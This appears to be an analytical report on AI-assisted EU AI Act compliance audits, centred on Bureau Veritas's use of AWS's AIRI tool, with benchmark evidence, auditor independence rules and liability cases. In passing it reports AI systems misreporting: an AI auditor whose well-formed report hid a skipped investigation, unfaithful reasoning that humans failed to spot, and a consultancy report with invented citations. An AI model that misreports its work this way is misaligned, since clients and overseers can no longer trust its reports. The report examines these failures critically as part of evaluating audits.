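Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A one-point difference could turn a fail into a pass if the scores are 3 and 4, though it hardly matters if they are 1 and 2.

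When Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the experts, it was usually too strict, while o3 mini was almost always too lenient, which is more dangerous in an audit. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts'. When the researchers told it to be harsh, the gap shrank to 0.13, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, so it had apparently also lowered scores that were not too high.

AIReg-Bench is easier than an audit in two ways. Each model receives the right article and the relevant excerpt, so it never has to search for them. The instructions for inventing violations also ruled out lies and missing details in the excerpts. For example, the traffic company's document states that its data don't adequately cover the outlying areas. A real vendor might not have noticed the problem, or might have left it out.

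### Newer models and harder tasks

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear in the studies below, followed by stronger models. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of AIReg-Bench with 2026 models. Newer models would probably score higher, although there is little room to improve because the experts themselves disagree. The excerpts and scores are also public, so a newer model's training data may include the answers.

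Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested GPT-5.5 on 110 questions about the Act. Its answers met every criterion experts had written for 85% to 89% of the questions, depending on how it looked up the law and whether a simulated user challenged its first answer. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with all of them. The consultancy regenold, where the authors work, organised the test.

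Two of the five specialised assistants also tested beat GPT-5.5 on the overall score, which includes brevity, speed and choice of citations, but neither clearly led in fully correct answers. Building a specialised product around a language model, as AWS has done, does not by itself make the model's interpretation of the law more accurate.

Language models did much worse in a German experiment on a whole audit. For *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) built a team of AI agents to audit a fictitious manufacturer against IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for information security. The agency responsible for the method had written the case, including the correct answers. The best model, GPT-4.1, gave the right verdict on only 32% of the 3,497 requirements. Always answering "yes" would have scored 82%, because the company meets most of the requirements.

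GPT-4.1 answered "yes" 1,212 times, although the company met 2,854 requirements. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find passages that mentioned a security measure but could not tell whether those passages proved that the company had carried it out. Some of this strictness may be justified, because the case files may not contain proof of every measure.

The models in that experiment were small or already dated, so 32% is a poor guide to how current models would score. *ReCon* (2026) has the same limitation, since it tested eight small, openly available models on 93 information security controls. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. AIRI may well run on a much stronger model.

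### Four ways to fail

An assessment that relies on a language model can go wrong in at least four ways. The table shows which parts of Bureau Veritas's service would probably catch each mistake:

| Mistake | Repeated runs | Direct testing | On-site visit | Auditor's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the law | Only if the runs differ | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the auditor knows the Act and checks the controls |
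| Missing evidence | Sometimes | If it concerns the system's behaviour | Often, if the assessors ask for it | Only if the auditor searches the whole submission |
| Believing untrue documents | No | Yes, for behaviour | Yes, for working practices | Rarely |
| Being consistently wrong | No | If the fault affects behaviour | Sometimes | Yes, if the auditor rechecks unanimous passes |

Different products often make the same mistake about the law. In one question from Virgolin and colleagues, a contractor licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and runs it under its own brand, so it has to look up the duties of both providers and deployers. The answers failed on this point in 39 of 48 gradings, and the example answer in the paper leaves out the deployer's duties. For a bank that builds its own hiring software, the same mistake would leave the deployer's duties in Article 26 out of the assessment.

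Some of the marked errors are debatable. One question was whether a system that removes duplicate records for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The correct answer under the marking scheme was a plain "no", and "not necessarily" counted as wrong. But the Act's exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer.

The law also changes. The questions cover the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus, and one still uses 2 August 2026 as the cut-off date for older high-risk systems. A model trained on older texts could repeat that date on every run. Supplying the current text should help, since GPT-4o's kappa in AIReg-Bench dropped from 0.775 to 0.654 when the researchers withheld the Act's articles.

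A lawyer could catch many such errors by reviewing AIRI's controls once, before any client's audit. Otherwise a mistake in a control affects every client until someone corrects it. Testing the software directly would not help, because a test does not show what the law requires.

A model can interpret the law correctly and still reach a wrong verdict if evidence is missing. Before judging anything, Muth and Margraf's agents had to list the company's computer systems, rooms and business processes. The most thorough model found 57% of the entries on the official list. A server the agents miss is left out of all later checks.

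Repeated runs help if each search finds different files, but not if every run uses the same incomplete list. On a site visit, an assessor can ask who decides which recruiters may override a rejection and where the software stores that setting.

Citations speed up the auditor's review, but they cannot show what the model overlooked. In *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor examined 100 records of other AI agents at work. With a strict report format, 98.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's findings cited a real step and quoted it exactly, compared with 48.3% without the format. The paper also describes a case where the report was well formed but an investigation had been skipped, which a separate record of the tools used revealed. Bureau Veritas's auditors would need a similar record, including a list of the client's files that AIRI never opened.

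A product's documents can be untrue even if nobody lies, because developers often change a product without updating the manual. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in program code, giving them both true and false notes about the code. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. This is a weakness in an auditor, because a vendor's technical file consists largely of assurances.

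When the model was given false assurances, a separate step that checked each note against the code recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. AIRI could make similar comparisons when a vendor submits source code, but a staff training policy has no code to compare it with.

Audits without language models have this weakness too. *PASTA* (2026) notes that most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their main evidence. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve public tools, only two of which use AI. It lists the failure to validate users' input among the shortcomings and warns of "a false sense of compliance". *GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) acknowledges that its risk assessment program, an early AI tool,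 also depends on accurate input and cannot tell whether a safeguard works.

An assessor can best check claims about a product's behaviour by testing the product. Logs can help, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that an assessor should check their completeness against a record that the agent does not write. For hiring software, an assessor could compare the vendor's log of overridden rejections with a customer's list of the people it interviewed. The assessor has to visit the site to check claims about staff and procedures.

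A model can still make consistent errors when it has the right law and all the evidence. For example, o3 mini was too lenient in AIReg-Bench. Semantic entropy, AIRI's measure of disagreement between runs, cannot detect a model that is too lenient every time.

A second model may help less than one would expect. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini come from different companies, but in AIReg-Bench they agreed more with each other (kappa 0.92) than with the experts (0.775 and 0.730). Each scored 42.5% of the excerpts too high. An auditor who looked only at excerpts on which the models disagreed would probably have missed many of these errors.

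On other tasks, models often disagree. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) had several models check automated software workflows against a checklist. Their overall kappa was only 0.28, and they agreed on 33% of the assessments about permissions. An auditor can use such disagreements to decide where to look, but 35% of the criteria still needed a further decision, which takes time.

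An auditor can most reliably find consistent errors by judging a random sample of the controls that AIRI passed unanimously, without seeing AIRI's reasoning.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Most of these remedies depend on an auditor who is willing and able to overrule the software. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) compared how well human raters and six language models detected unfaithful reasoning, roughly an explanation that does not match the real grounds for an answer, in the same 15 cases. The human raters detected it in none of the cases, and the models detected it in six on average. The raters were not auditors, the models are old and 15 cases are very few, but the result suggests that people can struggle to notice when a fluent explanation is unfaithful.

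Software design can make careless approval easier. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026) rated 13 compliance tools and found that some let a single user sign off the answers for an entire framework. If AI also writes those answers, many claims can get very little human checking. The ratings cover design and do not show how people use the tools.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than design. Marino and colleagues expected their experts to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt, including judging how realistic it was. At that pace, one auditor would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to review 300 controls. Bureau Veritas would need several auditors to review every verdict that carefully within a few days, so a client should ask how many hours of human review the price includes.

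Financial auditors have used automated tools for longer. The British audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor such tools in its *Thematic Review* (2025). It found that all six tested tools before use, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly monitored how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing. Only two stated a tool's limitations in their approval forms.

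The firms also acknowledged that their existing procedures might not cover the extra risks of AI, and they planned to change those procedures. The FRC gathered most of its evidence in 2024, when the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids, so their practice may have improved since.

The FRC (2025) issued guidance on AI alongside the review and said that such tools have "significant potential to enhance audit quality". Later guidance covers generative AI and AI agents, with examples such as a tool that reviews contracts. ACCA, an accountants' association, says in its summary, *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, that accountability for audit quality has not changed.

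Given the FRC's criticism, it would be useful to know how often Bureau Veritas's auditors overturn AIRI's verdicts. A rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the auditors are not really checking its verdicts. To tell which, Bureau Veritas would have to plant some wrong verdicts and count how many its auditors correct.

### How often human experts agree

Defenders of automated audits can reply that people disagree and miss things too. The experts in AIReg-Bench had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. This is another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. One excerpt about risk management in credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the variation came from one strict expert and one lenient one, without whom alpha would have been 0.786.

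This 0.651 can't fairly be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863, which measures agreement with the median of three people and so evens out individual quirks. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on 60 excerpts, testing whether a model came as close to the other experts' scores as a given expert did. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two each, and the other seven models for none.

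The best model of 2025 was therefore about as good at this narrow task as a person with legal training and a short course on the Act. Experienced certification auditors might agree with one another more often than these experts did, but their work also includes interviews and tests on which people can disagree.

High raw agreement can also be misleading, because two people who approve most answers will often agree by chance. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged an AI product's answers, though not as compliance auditors. They gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.359.

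Some evidence from accounting suggests that audit quality varies between firms. ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* (2025) reports that the regulator is concerned that the quality gap between the top tier and other firms auditing large public companies and banks may be growing.

This is a good reason to compare AIRI with real auditors rather than a perfect one. But AIRI's errors can spread further than a human auditor's. A lenient auditor in Madrid affects only that auditor's clients, and a stricter colleague may notice. If AIRI is too lenient about human oversight, the error can reach every client in every country, though AWS could correct it everywhere with one update once somebody found it.

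### What a validation would need

AWS and Bureau Veritas could answer many of these doubts with a blind comparison between AIRI and experienced auditors. Both would assess the same versions of the same AI systems, with the same documents and testing access. Two auditors would work on each system independently, and a third would settle their disagreements. Since most of the official standards are missing, everyone would have to agree on the controls beforehand.

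The organisers should plant faults in some of the systems, such as a missing override button that the manual still describes. Human auditors miss things too, and without planted faults, an error that both the auditors and AIRI made would count as agreement.

Suppose that the study covers 20 systems with 300 controls each, and that 300 of the 6,000 controls are not met. The following results are invented:

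| AIRI's verdict | Control really met | Control really not met |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 5,415 | 30 |
| Not met | 285 | 270 |

AIRI judges 94.75% of the controls correctly, but a program that passed every control would judge 95% correctly and find no faults. AIRI's error rates are more informative than its overall accuracy. It wrongly passes 10% of the unmet controls and wrongly fails 5% of the met ones. More than half of the 555 gaps it reports are false alarms, which an auditor would have to sort out.

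If a study found 30 wrong passes in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 14%. The range would be wider if the errors clustered in a few systems, as they probably would.

A separate group of auditors could then assess the same systems, using AIRI as they would for a client. The human check would be working if they wrongly passed only 2% of the unmet controls, but a rate of almost 10% would mean they were deferring to the software. The study should also record their hours, because a thorough review is of little commercial use if it takes as long as a manual audit.

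*Governance-as-Code* (2026) is a partial precedent. Its 43 automated checks for the AI Act reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with roughly a quarter of the labour. The paper also discloses its thresholds, so others can dispute them. But it covers only two systems, far too few to estimate error rates reliably.

AWS and Bureau Veritas should publish both error rates for each article of the Act, along with the language model used, the number of runs and the threshold for human review. They could do this without naming a client. They would also need to repeat the test whenever AWS changed the model. One accounting firm in the FRC's review re-approves every tool at least every three years, but OpenAI released several new models in 2026.

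Such a study would be expensive. If a manual audit takes three weeks, two independent audits of each of 20 systems would take 120 weeks of work, or more than two years for one person. A company of Bureau Veritas's size can afford this, and it could reuse the auditors' verdicts to test each new version of AIRI.

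## Whether the auditor is independent and who answers for mistakes

Even if AWS published AIRI's error rates, a client would still need to know who gains from a particular result and who pays if it is wrong. Bureau Veritas calls its assessment independent, which is probably true in the narrow sense auditors use. *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020), a guide from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and a vendor of hiring software doesn't control Bureau Veritas.

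Impartiality is harder to establish. A 2025 draft of the inspection standard, *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (iTeh Standards, 2026), defines it as objectivity about the outcome, so an inspection body must have no conflicts of interest or must have resolved them. Bureau Veritas has three commercial ties that could cause such conflicts: the client pays it, AWS supplies its software, and it sells clients help with improvements after the audit.

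### Which rules apply

The AI Act regulates the impartiality of notified bodies in Article 31 and their use of subcontractors in Article 33. Three ISO standards contain similar rules for other assessors: ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers of products, processes and services.

Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, authorities presume that a body meeting the relevant harmonised standards also meets the Article 31 requirements those standards cover. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, report that European accreditors prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies working under Annex VII, because these bodies examine both a product's documentation and its maker's quality management.

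Only the contract and general law apply to the maturity assessment, because Bureau Veritas neither carries it out as a notified body nor describes it as accredited work.

| Tie | Notified body under the AI Act | Accredited work under the ISO standards | Maturity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client pays | Allowed, if the body is independent of the provider | Allowed, if commercial pressure does not affect the result | Allowed |
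| AWS supplies the software | Allowed within limits; a subcontractor must meet Article 31 itself | Allowed, if the assessor checks the supplier and the software | Allowed |
| Bureau Veritas helps with improvements | Forbidden where it conflicts with the body's assessments | Forbidden for a product or management system that the same body certifies | Allowed |

A client can write one of the standards into its contract. ISO/IEC 17020 would probably fit best, because an inspection can rely on professional judgment and need not end in a certificate. If the client later wants a certificate from Bureau Veritas, the rules may disqualify the firm because of its earlier work.

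### The client pays

Companies usually pay their own assessors, even when the law requires the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires these bodies to be independent of the provider but does not ban such contracts. The draft of ISO/IEC 17020 forbids inspection bodies from paying their staff in a way that influences the results.

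A vendor that dislikes a harsh report may hire a different auditor the next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to be lenient. This pressure is weaker when the vendor wants to find its faults before the high-risk duties begin, because a lenient report would waste its money. It is stronger when the vendor wants something to show customers, since a lenient report serves that purpose.

Having someone else pay would help with this problem. A bank considering the hiring software could commission the assessment itself, and it would have good reason to want the faults found. But the bank would then decide what the auditors examine, and it might care more about data security than about older applicants.

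### AWS supplies the software

AWS sells the cloud and AI services on which many audited systems run. If the hiring software runs on AWS, a finding that an AWS component is weak would embarrass AWS, which built the audit tool. If the software runs on a competitor's cloud, AWS could gain if the audit finds a problem that one of its products would fix. There is no public evidence that AIRI's verdicts favour AWS in either way, but nobody outside AWS and Bureau Veritas can check.

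The recommendations are a more concrete concern. AIRI maps each one to "specific AWS capabilities that can remediate the gap", according to AWS News. Suppose AIRI correctly finds that nothing stops the hiring software from using applicants' dates of birth. The vendor could fix this with a few lines of code, but the report might recommend an AWS filtering product instead. Bureau Veritas may have removed the references to AWS products from its own version.

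Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of any "operator" with an economic interest in the system it assesses. The term covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others, so a company that only rents out computing power is not automatically an operator. AWS would be one if it had developed the assessed system and sold it under its own name.

A notified body must also be independent of the provider's competitors. Amazon sells AI products, so some clients would be giving their source code to AIRI, a program that a competitor built. Using a competitor's software does not necessarily make an auditor dependent on that competitor. But Bureau Veritas promises an audit in days because it uses AIRI, and it would struggle to keep that promise if AWS withdrew the software.

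Article 33 would matter if AWS did part of the assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 33*, a subcontractor must meet Article 31, the provider must agree to its involvement, and the notified body takes full responsibility for its work. AWS resembles the maker of a measuring instrument if Bureau Veritas's auditors run AIRI themselves, but it looks much more like a subcontractor if AWS employees choose the tests or interpret the results for a client. As a subcontractor, it could hardly meet Article 31, which excludes companies directly involved in designing or marketing high-risk AI systems.

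The certification standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, has a similar restriction. Standards Malaysia's *ACB 6* (2020), which restates the standard's rules, bars certifiers from outsourcing audits to a management system consultancy. AWS does some work of this kind, since Dessertine-Panhard, who co-wrote its posts about AIRI, helps its customers set up AI governance processes. If Bureau Veritas used AWS staff in an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the accreditation body would have good reason to object.

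The draft of ISO/IEC 17020 requires an assessor to ensure that the software it uses itself is adequate, and explicitly mentions AI. It suggests validating the software before use and again after every change. The final standard came out on 27 March 2026, five days before Bureau Veritas launched its service. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, accredited inspection bodies have three years to adopt it.

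### Help with the improvements

Bureau Veritas says on its service page that "many organizations" hire it after the assessment to improve their governance, train staff or prepare for formal audits. This creates two risks. Bureau Veritas earns more if the assessment finds more gaps. And if its consultants write the vendor's oversight procedure, its auditors may be reluctant to call that procedure inadequate a year later.

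Article 31 of the Act bans notified bodies from consultancy as part of a wider ban on anything that might conflict with their independence of judgment. Under European Accreditation's guide, a body may not help any manufacturer, client or not, put measures in place to meet the requirements the body assesses, because the help could give the body an interest in how the manufacturer's competitors fare.

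The ISO standards are less restrictive. European Accreditation's *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) explains that under ISO/IEC 17065 a certifier may advise a client in fields where it does not certify, if it evaluates the risk to its impartiality. The certifier may not help design a product it will certify.

For management systems, the ban covers every part of the certifier's legal entity and every entity the certifier controls, according to the clause quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021). If a related company that the certifier does not control gave the advice, the usual remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying, as European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* shows.

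Bureau Veritas presents the AI assessment on the website of its cybersecurity business, which belongs to the same group as its certification business. If the two are sister companies and the cybersecurity consultants finish setting up a vendor's AI management system in January 2027, the certification company should not issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for that system before January 2029. The vendor could use another certifier, but it should know about this restriction before it accepts the consultants' help.

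The maturity report might cause a problem even if the client never buys help. The guide lets accredited bodies diagnose why a product failed only if their technicians commit to not recommending solutions. Similarly, Accredia (2016), Italy's accreditation body, says management system auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not offer the client specific solutions.

Bureau Veritas promises "remediation recommendations" in its press release. For example, an auditor might find that recruiters cannot override a rejection, then recommend giving every recruiter this permission and showing the override button before the applicant gets the e-mail. A client would probably find the recommendation more useful than the diagnosis alone, but the more useful the report is in this sense, the more it resembles consultancy.

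It is also unclear how accreditors would classify the assessment. If they treated it as an internal audit of the product, the guide would require Bureau Veritas to wait at least two years before certifying that product. If they treated it as a preliminary audit before certification, Bureau Veritas might not have to wait. European Accreditation (2024) distinguishes the two and accepts preliminary audits that do not compromise impartiality, but its answer concerns management systems, not products.

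The difference matters most to makers of products such as medical devices, which often need a notified body. A two-year wait that began in December 2026 would end in December 2028, after the AI duties for these products start on 2 August 2028. Notified bodies may also be scarce. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation under the AI Act might begin only in early 2027. A manufacturer that wants Bureau Veritas as its notified body should settle the question in writing before it orders a maturity assessment.

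### What would support the claim of independence

Bureau Veritas responds to these concerns by saying that the assessment is independent, that AIRI speeds up the work "without compromising thoroughness or independence", and that qualified auditors control the critical decisions. Human control is a good safeguard against AIRI's mistakes and any bias towards AWS, if the auditors really check. It does much less to address the other two ties, because the client pays the auditors' employer, which also sells the follow-up work.

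Bureau Veritas could make its claim more credible with a few disclosures and rules:

- **Payments:** it could disclose whether AWS earns money from each audit, and whether either company earns a commission when a client buys a recommended product.
- **Access to files:** it could tell clients where AIRI runs and which AWS employees, if any, can see what they submit.
- **Neutral recommendations:** the report could describe what a fix must do without naming a product, or name products from several suppliers.
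- **Separate teams:** the assessors could have no part in selling or carrying out improvements, and no bonus that depends on them. A different firm could reassess any procedure that Bureau Veritas helped to write.

To test AIRI for bias toward or against AWS, Bureau Veritas could take the documents of a system that runs on AWS, replace the names of the AWS services with those of equivalent Microsoft or Google services, and run AIRI on both versions several times. If AIRI has no such bias, the verdicts should differ only by the normal variation between runs. The test would require services that are equivalent in practice, but it would cost far less than a full validation.

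### Rana Plaza and the scope of an audit

Bureau Veritas has defended itself in court over audits that did not cover a fatal danger. The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed in April 2013. The collapse killed 1,130 people and injured 2,520, according to *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* (2017) by Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff, whose law firm represented Bureau Veritas in the case.

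The Canadian retailer Loblaw sold clothes made in the building. It had hired Bureau Veritas to check working conditions at one of the factories, in what Agarwal and colleagues describe as two limited "social audits". The audits did not cover the building's structure.

Survivors of the Rana Plaza collapse in Bangladesh and relatives of the dead sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario in *Das v. George Weston*. They argued that Bureau Veritas had been negligent in its audits and in failing to advise Loblaw to have the structure checked, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit (re Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh)*. The first court dismissed the case in July 2017.

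The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the dismissal in December 2018. *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim* (Pitel, 2018) explains that the court applied the law of Bangladesh, where the harm occurred. Most of the claims were too late under that law, and the court found it "plain and obvious" that the others would fail. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal.

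The court reasoned that an auditor owes outsiders no duty to do work beyond its limited assignment, and Bureau Veritas had never agreed to inspect the structure. The firm therefore won without a trial on whether it had done the agreed work well. But the judges accepted that an auditor might owe outsiders a duty within the scope of what it had agreed to do, according to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*.

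By the same reasoning, an auditor's liability for an AI assessment would depend heavily on the assessment's scope. If the contract covers logs and human oversight but not age discrimination, an older applicant unfairly rejected by the software would have little chance of holding the auditor responsible. If it covers age discrimination and the auditor tests for it carelessly, the applicant has a better argument, though not necessarily a winning one.

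The judgment is not a reliable guide to what a European court would decide. Pitel found the duty of care analysis possibly its most "disquieting" part, because there was hardly any Bangladeshi case law on the point and the court had to rely on experts who argued from Indian and English cases. A French or German court would usually apply different law to an applicant's claim.

The case also shows that changing who pays does not ensure a complete audit. The retailer, not the factory, commissioned the audits, and they still left out the building. The draft of ISO/IEC 17020 requires an inspection body to tell its client if it considers the proposed method or criteria inappropriate. A client that puts this rule in its contract can at least expect a warning when the scope leaves out something important.

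### Breast implants and the duty to be alert

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a notified body's responsibility in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland*. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008. In 2010, French authorities established that the French manufacturer had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Schmitt had the implants removed in 2012. The manufacturer was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The manufacturer had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body.

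TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV Rheinland never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

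The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices law of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have a duty to be alert. If a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations and could not use its discretion as a reason to do nothing.

The judges also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who use the devices, but this did not give Schmitt a right to compensation under EU law. National law decides when a negligent notified body has to pay, as long as it treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible. The requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance did not create that right either. Article 31 of the AI Act has a similar insurance requirement,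 so the same reasoning would probably apply there.

A French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but the German courts that had dealt with such cases rejected the claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The French litigation continued for years after the Toulon decision.

The ruling does not cover a voluntary assessment, and a job applicant would have a harder case than Schmitt. Schmitt's lawyers could cite a law that gave the notified body a role in protecting patients, but no law gives the maturity report a similar role for applicants.

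If courts applied a duty to be alert to AI-assisted audits, AIRI could increase the auditor's exposure. TÜV Rheinland could argue that its eight visits had given it no reason for suspicion, but AIRI may leave a record of every run, including a single "not met" result that was overridden because the other nine runs gave a different one. An injured person's lawyer could present that run as a warning that Bureau Veritas ignored. Bureau Veritas could reply that single runs are often wrong, but it would need error rates to prove it.

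### Who pays for a wrong report

Suppose AIRI wrongly passes the override control, an auditor signs the report, and an authority fines the hiring vendor in 2028. The vendor has to pay, because the provider is responsible for its product whatever an auditor told it. It could try to recover its loss from Bureau Veritas, but it would probably have to show that the firm had not taken the care it promised, and the contract may limit how much it can recover. Bureau Veritas might have a claim against AWS, but the two companies have not published their agreement.

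Clients can sometimes get money back for faulty work. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a review of a welfare compliance system. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged errors in the references and disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model from OpenAI. The government department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

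An academic at the University of Sydney found those errors because the government had published the report. A maturity report usually stays with the client, so an invented quotation from a technical file could go unnoticed unless the vendor checks it. The vendor knows its own documents well enough to do this, but it has little reason to question a passage that favours it.

TechCrunch reported in March 2026 that an anonymous post accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of falsely convincing customers that they complied with privacy and security rules. The accusations are not findings by a court or regulator. Delve denied them and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports.

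Whatever the truth about Delve, its reply shows why a client should know in advance who is responsible for each part of the work. When one company supplies the software and another signs the report, each can blame the other. The AI Act prevents this for notified bodies by making them fully responsible for their subcontractors' work. A client of the maturity assessment has to get Bureau Veritas to accept the same responsibility in the contract.

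The contract should state that Bureau Veritas is liable for AIRI's mistakes as it is for its own auditors' mistakes, and it should specify the maximum liability. It should also list what the assessment leaves out. The client could ask for proof that the firm's insurance covers errors made by AI software. The draft of ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to estimate their potential liabilities and set aside enough insurance or reserves to cover them. Those liabilities are difficult to estimate without error rates.
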